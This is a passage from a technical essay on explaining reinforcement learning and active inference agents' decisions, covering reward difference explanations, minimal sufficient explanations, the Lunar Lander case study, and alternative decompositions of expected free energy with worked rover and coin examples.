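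If A is better than B on every component, *d* is 0. The formula from Juozapaitis and colleagues then returns the single largest advantage, because it requires a total strictly greater than 0 and an empty set adds up to 0. But they write that both halves of the MSX are empty in this case, which would show the user that the agent found no disadvantage in A. A program has to handle this case separately to produce that result.

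The strict inequality also causes a problem in MSX−. With differences of +5, +3 and −5, the advantage of 5 equals *d* but does not exceed it, so MSX+ needs both advantages and *v* is 5. No set of disadvantages exceeds 5, so MSX− has no solution. Accepting a total equal to *v* would fix this, because an advantage of 5 against a disadvantage of 5 already fails to justify A. But it would also leave MSX− empty whenever MSX+ has a single member, and the rover's operator would then see no disadvantages.

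### What an MSX certifies

Juozapaitis and colleagues describe the MSX as a certificate for the agent's preference. In the worked example, the certificate is the inequality 10 > 8. A reader who accepts the agent's estimates can conclude from it that the agent prefers A, without checking the remaining advantages, which could only widen the margin. The chart should also print *d*, because MSX− can leave out some disadvantages. In the variant with −7 and −1, the bars show 10 against 7, so the reader can't tell from them that the full disadvantage is 8.

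Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) give a precise condition for such a certificate in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*. They call an explanation sound if the differences it lists, each multiplied by a weight, add up exactly to the margin between the two actions. For reward components every weight is 1, so a complete RDX is sound. They then extend MSX+ to agents that use a neural network to combine predicted quantities, such as future damage to a base, into a score. For these agents, each weight is the average slope of the network's output with respect to that quantity, taken along the straight line from B's predictions to A's.

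An example from Lin and colleagues shows that an MSX can accurately report an agent's estimates even when those estimates are wrong and lead to a bad decision. In a strategy game called Tug of War, the agent faced a large attack in the bottom lane and had the resources to stop it, but it bought only one building and lost. When Lin and colleagues compared this choice with a stronger defence, the main reason in the MSX was the damage the agent expected to inflict in the top lane. The full list also showed that the agent rated the alternative as better for defending the bottom lane, but not by enough to change its choice. They suspect the error came from training, because the opponent the agent trained against had never beaten it with such an attack.

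A certificate can also be less secure than it looks. Erwig and colleagues tested theirs on an agent that moves around a grid collecting fruit, worth 2 each, while lightning strikes at random. A strike subtracts 1 and ends the game. There are nine reward types, one for lightning and the rest for the places where fruit grows. The three largest advantages of moving right rather than up total 0.22, and the four disadvantages total 0.20. The difference is 0.02, a hundredth of the value of one fruit, so even small errors in the components could invalidate the certificate. Across all pairs of actions, the certificate needed only one reward type in the vast majority of cases. This is encouraging, but it comes from one artificial task.

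The members of MSX+ are "necessary" only in a limited sense. If any one of them is removed from the set, the rest no longer outweigh the disadvantages, but the agent might still prefer A. With differences of +4, +4, +4 and −5, MSX+ contains two of the 4s, because two are enough to outweigh the 5. If either one is removed from the scores, the agent still prefers A, 8 to 5, because the other two 4s remain. Removing one advantage reverses the preference only if that advantage is larger than the whole margin, which here is 7. In the worked example the margin was 3, so removing either the 6 or the 4 would reverse the preference, but removing the 1 would not.

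If removing one advantage would reverse the preference, then no set of advantages without it can outweigh the disadvantages, so MSX+ must include it. MSX+ may also include advantages whose removal alone would not reverse the preference.

The bars also don't show when the agent expects each reward, whereas Ruggeri and colleagues' breakdown by time step does. A treasure bar of 9 could come from one large reward on the next step or many small ones spread over the whole trip.

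### Khan's stricter standard

An MSX for A over B gives no reason to think that A beats C. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, had earlier asked for more: one set of reasons had to prove that the recommended action beat every alternative. Each of their reasons is a term λ_i r_i, where r_i is a reward and λ_i is the number of times the agent can expect to receive it. The explanation keeps *k* terms and assumes the worst about the rest, replacing the reward in each omitted term with the lowest value that type of reward can take:

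V = Σ_{i≤k} λ_i r_i + Σ_{i>k} λ_i r_i^min

The terms whose value rises most when they are counted come first, and *k* is the smallest number for which V exceeds the Q-value of every other action.

The rover shows how much stricter this is. If the trip is treated as a single step, fuel costs 1 or 4, a crash costs 10, and the treasure brings 10. In the worst case for every term, the rover uses 4 in fuel, crashes and gets no treasure, so the bridge scores −4 − 10 + 0 = −14. Including the 90% chance of reaching the treasure raises the score to −5, and including the 90% chance of not crashing raises it to 4. The score passes the detour's 6 only when the bridge's true fuel cost of 1 is also included, which raises it to 7. This explanation therefore needs three reasons, while MSX+ needed one, and the three include the treasure, which the rover is more likely to reach by the detour.

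Juozapaitis and colleagues object to the worst-case assumption because the agent has estimates for the omitted terms and based its choice on them. Erwig and colleagues add that an action may beat each of its rivals for a different reason, and the explanation then has to include them all. They also claim that the method in effect needs a reward component for every state, which would limit it to small problems. That is true of its basic form, but Khan and colleagues also give a version with one term for each value of each reward variable, which they ran on a university course-advising problem with 117.4 million states. Each explanation took about a second once they had computed the best policy and the runner-up action.

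The explanations were short despite the strict standard. In course advising, one of the four possible terms was enough in 134 starting states, and two were enough in the other 48. For a system that prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands, none of 382 explanations used more than 6 of the 19 terms. Explanations generally needed more terms when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

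These explanations were short but not contrastive. The reason given for one pair of courses was that the student would complete six courses by the final term "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". A student who preferred another pair would not learn from this what was wrong with their choice. Students who tried the system kept asking why one action was better than another, and Khan and colleagues extended it to show the same terms for the student's preferred action. The student can then subtract one action's terms from the other's, but only for the terms that the program selected to prove its recommendation optimal. An RDX instead gives the difference between the two actions for every reward component. Saulières's survey lists six works that combine RDXs, MSXs or the component Q-values with other explanation methods.

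### The Lunar Lander case study

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried both kinds of chart on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft. At each step, the agent fires the main, left or right engine, or does nothing. It receives 100 for landing safely and −100 for crashing, and the main and side engines each have a fuel penalty. The remaining components are shaping rewards, which guide a learning agent towards the goal before it first gets there. They depend on the craft's angle, whether its legs touch the ground, its distance from the landing pad and its speed.

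Their drDQN agent learned to land consistently. Near the pad, the shaping rewards for speed and distance dominated the MSX for firing the main engine rather than doing nothing, although the researchers had expected the agent's choices there to depend mostly on avoiding a crash. They report that the same was generally true at other decision points, but give no count. MacGlashan and colleagues later found a similar pattern in the same game with a different algorithm and a different measure. On average over ten trials, the shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity had a large influence on the agent's decisions throughout training. They saw this as a possible sign that the agent relied too much on shaping.

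A policy that is careful about crashing can still have a small crash bar. The RDX compares firing the engine for one step with doing nothing for one step, and the agent follows its usual policy afterwards in both cases. A competent policy can usually make up for one idle step. If idling raises the chance of a crash from 1% to 1.2%, the crash bar is only 0.2 (ignoring the discount factor), even though the penalty for a crash is 100. Modest differences in the shaping rewards are then enough to dominate the MSX. Some shaping rewards also largely cancel over an episode, so the size of a shaping bar partly depends on how the designer wrote the reward. The case study gives a practitioner good reason to check the shaping rewards, but it does not yet show that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

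The HRA agent never learned to land. It either rose out of the frame or toppled over and hit the ground. Shortly before one crash, its RDX for doing nothing rather than firing the main engine showed that the agent expected smaller penalties for fuel, speed and instability. When each penalty has its own policy, ending the episode quickly looks attractive because it avoids further penalties.

This HRA agent also produced the large positive values for penalties that led Juozapaitis and colleagues to the fault in Adam. A single Q-value would have hidden the error, because positive totals are normal in a game that gives a reward of 100 for landing. The speed penalty, which they used as their example, may not be the best example. MacGlashan and colleagues name only the crash penalty and the two engine costs as components that can never be positive. In the standard simulator, the speed component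 depends on the change in speed, so it is positive whenever the craft slows down, though Juozapaitis and colleagues used a slightly modified simulator that may have differed. Any positive value for fuel cost must be wrong, but a positive value for speed is suspicious only if it is very large, as theirs was.

### Removing a reward

Deleting a bar from an RDX doesn't always show what the agent would have done without that reward. Suppose action A leads to a junction where the agent can take either gold worth 10 or treasure worth 8, and B leads straight to treasure worth 7. The agent's policy takes the gold at the junction, so A is worth 10 and B is worth 7. The RDX is gold +10 and treasure −7, and the MSX consists of the same two bars. Both bars are accurate, and they sum to A's advantage of 3. Deleting the gold bar leaves only treasure −7, which favors B. But without the gold reward, the agent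 could take the treasure worth 8 at the junction, so A would still be better.

An agent retrained with no reward for gold still chooses A, because it takes the treasure at the junction, which makes A worth 8. Removing the gold bar from the original agent's reward differences leaves only the −7, which wrongly predicts that the agent would choose B.

| | A: gold | A: treasure | A: total | B: total | Choice |
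|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 | A |
| Gold bar deleted | – | 0 | 0 | 7 | B |
| Agent retrained without gold | – | 8 | 8 | 7 | A |

Deleting the bar for gold doesn't change the agent's policy at the junction, so the agent still passes up treasure worth 8 to collect gold that no longer counts. The treasure part of A was 0 only because the agent was going to take the gold. The earlier table, which removed one kind of reward at a time from the rover's scores, avoided this problem by keeping the rover's behaviour on the far side fixed.

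After a reward is deleted, the best policy for the remaining rewards collects at least as much of them as the old policy did, so each action's reduced score is a lower limit on its value to the retrained agent. In the example, the limits are 0 for A and 7 for B, while the true values are 8 and 7. Comparing two lower limits doesn't show which true value is higher. The prediction is safe if the agent has no decisions left to make after A or B, or if removing the reward wouldn't change those decisions.

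"It chose A for the gold" is therefore true, but whether it would have chosen B without the gold depends on how the gold is removed. If a thief takes it without the agent knowing, the agent still chooses A, because its estimates haven't changed. If a designer removes gold from the existing agent's scores, it chooses B. If the designer retrains it without gold, it chooses A for the treasure. A correct RDX describes what follows from each action under one fixed policy, so it can predict the effect of removing a score, but not what an agent trained on different rewards would do.

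MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limitations of decomposition, and it affects their own measure of influence. They define a component's influence in a given state as the distance between the action of the best policy and the action of the best policy for the other components alone. In the junction example, gold's influence is zero by this definition, since both policies choose A. To save computation, though, they delete the component from the existing Q-values instead of retraining, and measure how far the preferred action moves. Gold decides the choice by this measure, because deleting it changes the preferred action.

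Lunar Lander's engines can also take continuous settings, and for these actions MacGlashan and colleagues simplify further. They take the slope of the full Q-value at the agent's current action and subtract the slope with one component deleted, which leaves the slope of that component alone. This measures how quickly the component's value changes as the action changes, so it is a continuous counterpart of an RDX bar. Like RDX, it depends on a fixed policy.

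To find out what a differently rewarded agent would do, someone has to train one, but the new agent may differ from the original in ability as well as preference. If the agent retrained without gold had chosen B, it might simply not have explored the junction enough to find the treasure worth 8. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that compares two policies trained on different reward functions and sets three conditions to separate disagreements caused by different preferences from those caused by different abilities.

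## What does an expected free energy breakdown say about a choice?

The parts of a learned Q-value are tied to one fixed policy. An active inference agent calculates the expected free energy G of each plan whenever it has to choose, instead of storing such values. Because the agent has just calculated the parts of G, they are good candidates for a faithful explanation of its choice. However, the action often depends on other quantities as well as G.

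### Two ways to split G

Take a plan π with a single step. Let Q(s | π) be the agent's prediction of the hidden state after that step, Q(o | π) its prediction of the observation, and Q(s | o, π) what it would believe about the state after observing *o*. Let C(o) be the probability of *o* under the prior preferences. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, define G for such a plan. Without their terms for learning, the definition is

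G(π) = E[ ln Q(s | o, π)⁻¹ + ln Q(s | π) − ln C(o) ],

where E is the average over the states and observations that the agent predicts under π. Grouping the first two terms gives the first common split:

G(π) = − E[ ln Q(s | o, π) − ln Q(s | π) ] − E[ ln C(o) ]

= − information gain − pragmatic value.

Information gain is high for plans whose observations would change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state, and pragmatic value is high for plans that lead to preferred outcomes. Both have a minus sign in the formula for G because lower G is better.

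The second split comes from Bayes' rule, by which Q(s | o, π) / Q(s | π) = P(o | s) / Q(o | π). Substituting this into the definition gives

G(π) = E[ ln Q(o | π) − ln C(o) ] − E[ ln P(o | s) ]

= risk + ambiguity.

Risk penalizes a plan when it would produce outcomes more or less often than the agent prefers. Ambiguity penalizes a plan when it leads to states that produce noisy observations. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of switching on a light in the dark, which reduces ambiguity because the agent can then see more reliably where things are.

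The two splits are equal only if the preferences concern observations and the agent updates its beliefs exactly. Da Costa and colleagues show that if the preferences concern hidden states, the risk over states is at least as large as the risk over outcomes. Information gain and pragmatic value then don't account for all of the expected free energy, so an explanation that lists only those two terms is incomplete.

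In the rover example, we can treat the trip as one step and the bridge's condition as the hidden state, with a 0.1 chance that the bridge is rotten. A sound bridge always holds and a rotten one always gives way. The rover observes the result of the trip, with the same preferences as before of 0.90 for treasure, 0.09 for coming home empty-handed and 0.01 for a crash. It also observes its fuel use, with preferences of 0.6 for 1 unit and 0.4 for 4 units.

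Crossing the bridge reveals its condition and so removes all of the rover's uncertainty, which is −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.325 nats. The detour reveals nothing about the bridge. The pragmatic value of the bridge's result is 0.9 ln 0.90 + 0.1 ln 0.01 = −0.555. The other entries are single logarithms.

| | Bridge | Detour | Bridge minus detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.325 | 0 | +0.325 |
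| Pragmatic value, fuel | −0.511 | −0.916 | +0.405 |
| Pragmatic value, result | −0.555 | −0.105 | −0.450 |
| Total (−G) | −0.741 | −1.022 | +0.281 |

(The last digits don't always add up because of rounding.) The bridge has the lower G, 0.741 against 1.022. Its information gain includes what the rover would learn from crashing, even though a crashed rover couldn't use that information. When G is split into risk and ambiguity instead, ambiguity is zero for both plans, so risk accounts for the whole difference.

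*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) explains that, for longer plans, the total G is the sum of the values for each future step up to the planning horizon. A breakdown can therefore also show at which step the agent expects each gain or loss.

### From G to a choice of plan

The agent turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. In a common version of this step, given in *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference*, the prior probability of a plan is softmax(−G), and its final probability is softmax(ln prior − F). F is the plan's variational free energy, which measures how badly the plan fits the observations so far.

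Other versions include two more quantities. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* multiplies G by a precision γ, which sets how strongly differences in G affect the probabilities. Friston and colleagues add ln E, where E is a prior probability that can represent habit. Da Costa and colleagues also mention E but write its term as −ln E. If E is a probability, the minus sign would make habitual plans less likely, so the plus sign fits.

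Putting these pieces together, the log-odds of plan A against plan B are

ln [Q(A) / Q(B)] = γ [G(B) − G(A)] + [ln E(A) − ln E(B)] + [F(B) − F(A)].

The softmax total is the same for both plans, so it cancels, and other plans don't affect the comparison. The result is an exact additive contrast, like a reward difference explanation (RDX). Each bracket can be split further into differences between A and B, but a breakdown of G covers only the first bracket.

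The other two brackets can reverse the choice. Suppose the precision γ is 1 and the rover has a habit of taking the detour, with E at 0.7 for the detour and 0.3 for the bridge. The habit adds ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.847 to the bridge's log-odds, which fall from 0.281 to −0.57. The rover now probably takes the detour, even though a breakdown of G favors the bridge. If γ is 5, the difference in G contributes 1.40 instead of 0.281, which raises the bridge's log-odds to 0.56 and makes the bridge the more likely choice again. Precision changes how much the parts of G weigh against habit without changing their proportions to one another.

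F is harder to present as a reason. It matters when the plans include steps already taken and the agent has to infer which plan it is carrying out. If the rover has just seen a landmark that only the bridge road passes, F favors the bridge plan regardless of what lies ahead. The landmark is evidence that the rover is following that plan, not a reason to follow it. If two plans agree on every step so far, their F terms are equal and don't affect the choice between them.

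Some agents use neither term. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) leaves both out of its main formula, so the breakdown of G is complete for an agent built that way. An engineer therefore has to check the selection rule in the code before presenting G as the reason for a choice.

In the same description, the agent samples its plan at random from the softmax probabilities. With no habits and γ at 1, the rover takes the bridge 57% of the time and the detour 43%. G explains these probabilities, but when the rover takes the detour, no part of G explains why it did so rather than cross the bridge, because the draw was random.

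### When several plans start with the same action

An operator usually asks about an action, such as why the rover is inspecting the bridge, rather than about a whole plan. Da Costa and colleagues score an action by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that contain it at the current step, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Without habits or past evidence, the log-odds of actions *a* and *b* are

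ln Σ e^(−γG(π)) over the plans starting with *a* − ln Σ e^(−γG(π)) over the plans starting with *b*.

If each action starts only one plan, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and leave the difference in G. If an action starts several plans, the logarithm applies to a sum, so the result no longer separates into an information part and a preference part.

For example, suppose the rover has three plans, with G at 1.0 for "cross", 1.4 for "inspect, then cross" and 1.5 for "inspect, then detour". Crossing is the best plan because it has the lowest G. With γ at 1, the plans' probabilities are 0.44, 0.29 and 0.27. The two plans that begin with inspecting total 0.56, so the rover inspects. Comparing the best plan for each action would give reasons for crossing, even though the rover inspected.

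The log-odds in favor of inspecting are 0.24. The better of the two inspection plans contributes −0.4, because its G is higher by 0.4. The other 0.64 is ln(1 + e^(−0.1)), which appears only because a second plan also begins with an inspection. An accurate explanation would have to list this term separately. The term also depends on which plans the designer included, since adding a third inspection plan would raise the log-odds further.

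Higher precision reduces the problem. With γ at 5, crossing has a probability of 0.82 and the rover crosses. As precision grows, the best plan takes a larger share of the probability, and the contrast between actions approaches the contrast between their best plans. An explanation at the level of actions is therefore safer for an agent with high precision than for one with low precision.

Pruning can also leave an agent with only a partial score for the plan an operator asks about. Da Costa and colleagues describe agents that save computation by no longer evaluating a plan once its G is much worse than the best plan's, and then assigning it a very low probability. Such an agent can report what made it stop, but it must finish the evaluation to give a complete contrast.

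### Applying the minimal sufficient explanation

The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) works on any additive contrast, including a difference in G. But with only two terms, it can simplify almost nothing. If one term favors A and the other favors B, the MSX contains both. If both favor A, it contains either the larger one or nothing, depending on how the program handles a choice with no disadvantages.

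For the rover, the two terms are +0.325 for information gain and −0.045 for pragmatic value. According to the MSX, information outweighed preferences, which is true but hides a large advantage in fuel and a larger disadvantage in the result. Splitting pragmatic value by channel gives +0.405 for fuel and −0.450 for the result, while information gain stays at +0.325. Fuel alone doesn't outweigh the disadvantage, so MSX+ now contains both fuel and information. If the rover also observed its arrival time and the bridge had an advantage of 0.2 there, the MSX would omit that advantage and be shorter than the full list of terms.

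Pragmatic value splits this way when the preferences factorize, meaning that the preferred probability of a combination of observations is the product of their separate preferred probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so each channel gets its own term. If the rover's preference about fuel applied only on trips that ended with treasure, the preferences would not factorize, and part of the value would depend on the combination of fuel and treasure and could not be assigned to either channel alone.

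Information gain generally doesn't add across channels, even when the preferences factorize. One photograph from the rover's camera, which shows cracks on 80% of rotten bridges and 10% of sound ones, gives 0.113 nats of information about the bridge's condition. Two photographs with independent errors give 0.186 nats together, less than twice 0.113, because the second partly repeats the first. Two observations can also give more information together than the sum of what each gives alone, as a coded message and its key do. Splitting the joint figure between two observations requires an additional rule.

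Friston and colleagues nevertheless calculate G in practice by adding risk, ambiguity and novelty (the information gained about the model's parameters) over the channels. With known probabilities, this sum gives the two photographs 0.227 nats, so it counts the overlap twice. An agent that uses this formula compares plans by the larger number, so its channel-by-channel breakdown accurately reflects how the agent decides but is inaccurate as a measure of what the rover would learn, much like the parts of an agent trained with the hybrid reward architecture.

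Information gain can also be split by what the agent learns about. Friston and colleagues use separate terms for hidden states, model parameters and whole candidate models. These terms add up to the total because each counts only what the observation reveals beyond the terms before it, so the size of each term depends on the order. With the split, an operator can see whether the agent chose an action to check one bridge or to learn how reliable the camera is, which is more useful than knowing only that it sought information.

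An MSX for the agent's actual choice should cover the full log-odds, not just G. For the rover with a habit of taking the detour and γ at 1, the detour's advantages are +0.847 for habit and +0.450 for the result, and its disadvantages are −0.405 for fuel and −0.325 for information. Habit alone outweighs the disadvantages, which total 0.730, but a breakdown of G leaves habit out.

### Removing a term and planning again

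A planner that calculates G at decision time can repeat the calculation without one of the terms. For the one-step rover, leaving out information gain raises the bridge's G to 1.066, just above the detour's 1.022, so the rover takes the detour. Leaving out the fuel preference has the same effect, so both terms were necessary for the choice of the bridge. With only one step, recalculating gives the same result as deleting the term's bar from the chart.

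Planning again has an advantage when a choice leads to later decisions. In the earlier junction example, where A led to gold worth 10 or treasure worth 8 and B led to treasure worth 7, deleting the bar for gold wrongly predicted what an agent retrained without gold would choose. A planner with matching preferences has separate scores for "A, then gold", "A, then treasure" and "B". If its preference for gold is removed, it rescores all three, and "A, then treasure" wins by 8 to 7, so the planner makes the same choice as the retrained agent without any training.

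A trained Q-network can't do this, because its estimate for A is already based on the agent taking the gold. But the advantage comes from planning with a model at decision time rather than from expected free energy itself, so a reinforcement learning agent that plans with a model could also drop a reward and plan again.

Some software supports such tests. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* reproduces the settings of a standard simulation routine. With these settings, a user can choose "Free Energy", "KL Control" or "Expected Utility" as the objective and can switch off habit learning. Da Costa and colleagues describe KL control as minimizing risk but not ambiguity.

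Removing a preference takes more care than removing a reward. A reward can be set to zero, but setting an outcome's preferred probability to zero makes the log of that probability minus infinity, so the outcome becomes infinitely bad instead of irrelevant. The designer can remove a whole channel by making its preferences uniform, which adds the same constant to G for every plan of the same length. Removing only the aversion to crashing requires the designer to decide which other outcome a crash should match in preference. If the agent prunes plans, it also has to repeat the pruning, because a plan it discarded under the full G might be the best one without the removed term.

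Replanning also makes "without the term" ambiguous. In *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), the expected free energy of an action depends on future courses of action and acts as a prior over later actions. The agent's score for A therefore includes a prediction of what it will do at the junction. If the designer removes the gold preference only from the present comparison, the agent still predicts that it will take the gold later, so A loses its value and the agent chooses B. If the designer removes the preference at every step, the agent predicts that it will take the treasure and chooses A. Both calculations are valid, so anyone explaining the choice has to specify which one they used.

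Planning again without a term also keeps the agent's current beliefs, which that term may have shaped. A rover that photographed the bridge yesterday out of curiosity still knows what the photograph showed when someone switches its curiosity off today. The test therefore shows what this rover would do now without the term, which may differ from what a rover that had never been curious would have done.

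Friston and colleagues removed terms of expected free energy for whole games, which answers that second question. Their agent sees one of three coloured balls at a time and has to discover which of 81 candidate rules determines the correct colour. Over 64 simulated games, it found the rule after 19.4 trials on average. Removing the information gain about parameters and models raised that average to 28.5 trials and lowered the agent's score from 150 to 89.2. Without any information gain, the score was 51 and the agent failed to find the rule in about half of the games.

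The comparison is well controlled because each pair of games used the same sequence of balls. But the agent had no informative preferences until it had settled on a rule, so removing all information gain left it choosing at random. The drop to 51 therefore measures the benefit of curiosity over random behaviour, rather than over pursuing preferences. The results are also averages over whole games, so they show what each term contributes to performance but not which term decided a particular choice. Finding that out requires restoring the agent's beliefs at the moment of the choice and rerunning that decision.

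### The case for explainability by design

Supporters of active inference make stronger claims than a breakdown of G alone would justify. *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023) says that a commitment to a generative model at one level "dissolves the explainability problem", because observers have direct access to the agent's beliefs and how it updates them. The paper adds that the model's factors have explicit labels, so an observer can read the factors' contributions directly from the model's structure.

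Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues argue in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) that all behaviour under active inference is an explainable mixture of exploration and exploitation, and that every difference in behaviour corresponds to an explicit difference in the world model. Wilson and colleagues describe an agent as mechanistically transparent because every internal variable has a defined role in the probability calculation, and semantically transparent because people can interpret those variables as beliefs and desires.

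The case for mechanistic transparency is strong when an agent explicitly calculates G. Every entry in the rover's table has a definition, an observer can recompute it from the model, and leaving it out has a predictable effect. An ordinary Q-network has no such entries. The rover's uncertainty is also explicit, so an observer can tell whether it crossed the bridge because it was confident or to gain information.

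*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa et al.) makes the broader claim that any reinforcement learning agent that meets certain assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit model and preferences. This equivalence is about behaviour. If the agent never calculated G, a breakdown of G has the weaknesses of any post-hoc explanation, and several breakdowns may fit the agent's behaviour equally well. For example, an observer who sees the rover avoid a bridge can't tell from that choice alone whether the rover assigns a high probability to crashing there or has an unusually strong preference against crashing.

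Albarracin and colleagues also propose agents that explain themselves. In the model of introspection they draw on, a higher level takes a lower level's inferences as input and forms beliefs about them. This could let an agent report how certain it was. But the higher level's beliefs are also inferences and can be wrong, so someone would still have to check its reports against the numbers the lower level used.

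### What the states mean

Even if observers know that a variable is a belief, they need meaningful labels for the hidden states to know what the belief is about. In small models, people supply these labels. *pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) describes a software package of the same name in which users can write down the arrays for the likelihood of observations, the transitions between states and the preferences. The person who fills in a column knows what it stands for, such as a rotten bridge.

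Even hand-built states can need explaining. Wilson and colleagues use a maze with cheese on one side, a shock on the other, and a cue that shows which is which. In their model, going left or right leads to one state that produces cheese or a shock with equal probability, while going to the cue leads to one of two other states. The cue yields 1 bit of information and the other actions yield none. If the hidden state were the side where the cheese lies, as a reader might expect, going right would also yield 1 bit, because finding cheese or a shock there would reveal the side.

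The rover's choice depends on a similar decision by the modeller about how to define the states. Suppose the model instead has a single state, "on the bridge", that produces treasure nine times in ten and a crash otherwise. The predicted outcomes and preferences are the same as before, but the rover no longer has a hidden condition to learn about. The information gain for the bridge drops from 0.325 to 0, its G rises to 1.066, and the rover takes the detour. This difference in behaviour corresponds to an explicit difference between the two models, as Da Costa and colleagues say it must. To understand what the rover gained, an operator who reads "information gain: 0.325" needs to know what the states represent and why the modeller defined them that way.

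Learned models make these breakdowns harder to interpret. Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, observe that existing implementations mostly use neural networks to represent the world model, and that an agent's belief states generally differ from the real states of its environment. A breakdown might show an information gain of 0.3 nats about a network's seventh latent variable. Even if that gain decided the action, the figure wouldn't help an operator who didn't know what the variable represents. Wilson and colleagues write that explainability improves if each state variable corresponds to a meaningful feature of the environment. Da Costa and colleagues concede that the theory doesn't specify which representations an agent should use.

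Pazem and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Their agent stores its world model as a graph in which each belief state belongs to exactly one observation, which gives the state its meaning. Several states can share an observation but differ in context, so the agent can learn to distinguish places that look alike. It learned to do this fully in a timed-response task and a small navigation task. An operator can then read a state as "at a wall", but still has to work out from the graph how it differs from other "at a wall" states.

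The labels on the terms of G also need checking. One term in the formula that Pazem and colleagues use rewards uncertainty about the next belief state, which they relate to expected information gain. They point out that this uncertainty may come from gaps in the agent's knowledge or from randomness in the environment. If it comes from randomness, an agent driven by this term alone could keep choosing actions with random outcomes and learn nothing from them. An explanation that called the term "information gain" would then be inaccurate, even though the term did determine the choice.

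These problems affect preferences less when the preferences are over observations such as a fuel reading or a crash signal, which have names before any learning. A designer who writes preferences over such observations gets labels as clear as those of reward components. But the meaning of the information term, which has no counterpart in a plain reward decomposition, depends on what the hidden states stand for.

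## Can the same choice be given different reasons by different breakdowns?

Most scores can be split into parts in more than one way. Even when the parts are clearly labeled, two splits can both be complete and accurate but give different reasons for the same choice.

### One coin, three reasons

Suppose an agent can either flip a fair coin and look at it, or place it heads up. The agent doesn't care whether it sees heads or tails, so its prior preferences are 0.5 for each, and it always sees the coin correctly. Flipping has an expected free energy G of 0, and placing has a G of 0.693 nats (the natural logarithm of 2). Lower is better, so the agent flips. The table shows three ways to break down these totals, with each term signed so that the terms add up to G.

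| Split | Flip | Place | Term that differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, pragmatic value | −0.693 + 0.693 = 0 | 0 + 0.693 = 0.693 | information gain |
| Risk, ambiguity | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.693 + 0 = 0.693 | risk |
| Entropy, expected energy | −0.693 + 0.693 = 0 | 0 + 0.693 = 0.693 | entropy of future states |

With information gain and pragmatic value, the agent flips because looking at a flipped coin removes 0.693 nats of uncertainty, while looking at a coin it placed itself removes none. With risk and ambiguity, it flips because it prefers heads and tails equally often, and flipping produces exactly that mix. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024, revised in 2026) interprets high entropy, which means the agent's predicted states are widely spread, as keeping options open. An operator could therefore be told that the agent was curious, that it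 wanted an even mix, or that it was keeping its options open, and each account would be complete and correct.

Removing a term doesn't show which account is right, because every removal leaves the two actions tied. Both score 0.693 without information gain, 0 without risk, and 0.693 without entropy. Each term is therefore necessary to the choice within its own split.

With uneven preferences, the splits give conflicting reasons for a choice, not just different names for the same reason. Suppose the agent prefers heads with a probability of 0.7. It still flips, because G is 0.087 for flipping and 0.357 for placing, a margin of about 0.27. In the first split, flipping gains 0.693 in information and loses 0.424 in pragmatic value, so the agent flipped despite its preference for heads. In the split into risk and ambiguity, the whole margin comes from flipping's lower risk. A 50% chance of heads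 is closer to the preferred 70% than a 100% chance is, so the agent flipped because of its preferences. The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) therefore includes a disadvantage under the first split but not under the second.

### Four formulations, two scores

Champion and colleagues compare four formulations of expected free energy from the literature and relate them as follows:

risk over observations + ambiguity

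= − information gain − pragmatic value

≤ risk over states + ambiguity

= − entropy of states + expected energy

Expected energy is the average negative log-probability of the predicted states and observations under the agent's joint preferences over both. The first equality follows from Bayes' rule. The remaining steps require the agent's preferences to use the same likelihood (the probability of each observation in each state) as its generative model. In any given state, the agent then prefers the observations that the state normally produces.

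The inequality comes from an extra term in the state-based score. This term is the expected divergence between what the agent would believe about the state after an observation and what its preferences imply about the state given the same observation, so it can't be negative. When the agent sees every state exactly, the term is zero and all four formulations are equal, which is why every row of the coin table has the same totals.

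A noisy sensor separates them. Suppose the agent reads the coin correctly only 60% of the time and has even preferences again.

| | Flip | Place | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation-based G | 0.673 | 0.693 | 0.020 |
| State-based G | 0.673 | 1.366 | 0.693 |

If the agent samples its action from softmax probabilities with a precision of 1, it flips 50.5% of the time with the observation-based score and 67% of the time with the state-based one. These are two different agents, so a breakdown of one agent's score would not accurately explain the other's choice.

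Champion and colleagues leave open whether the two scores lead to different behaviour, but they also write that minimizing the upper bound will minimize the lower score. A small change to the example shows that behaviour can differ and that the action with the lowest upper bound need not have the lowest score. If the agent prefers the heads-up state with a probability of 0.78, then under the shared likelihood it prefers readings of heads with a probability of 0.6 × 0.78 + 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.556. State-based G, the upper bound, is 0.861 for flipping and 0.921 for placing, so the agent flips the coin. Observation-based G is 0.679 for flipping and 0.677 for placing, so the agent places the coin, though the margin is tiny.

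The shared likelihood also limits what an agent can prefer. Suppose, as in an example from Champion and colleagues, that the agent wants its 60% sensor to read heads 80% of the time. Even a coin that always lies heads up gives that reading only 60% of the time, so no mixture of states is enough. Solving for the matching preferences over states gives 2 for one state and −1 for the other, which can't be probabilities. With this sensor, preferences over readings correspond to preferences over states only if the preferred probability of each reading is between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent outside that range has no state-based formulation under the shared likelihood, which leaves two of the four formulations as possible explanations.

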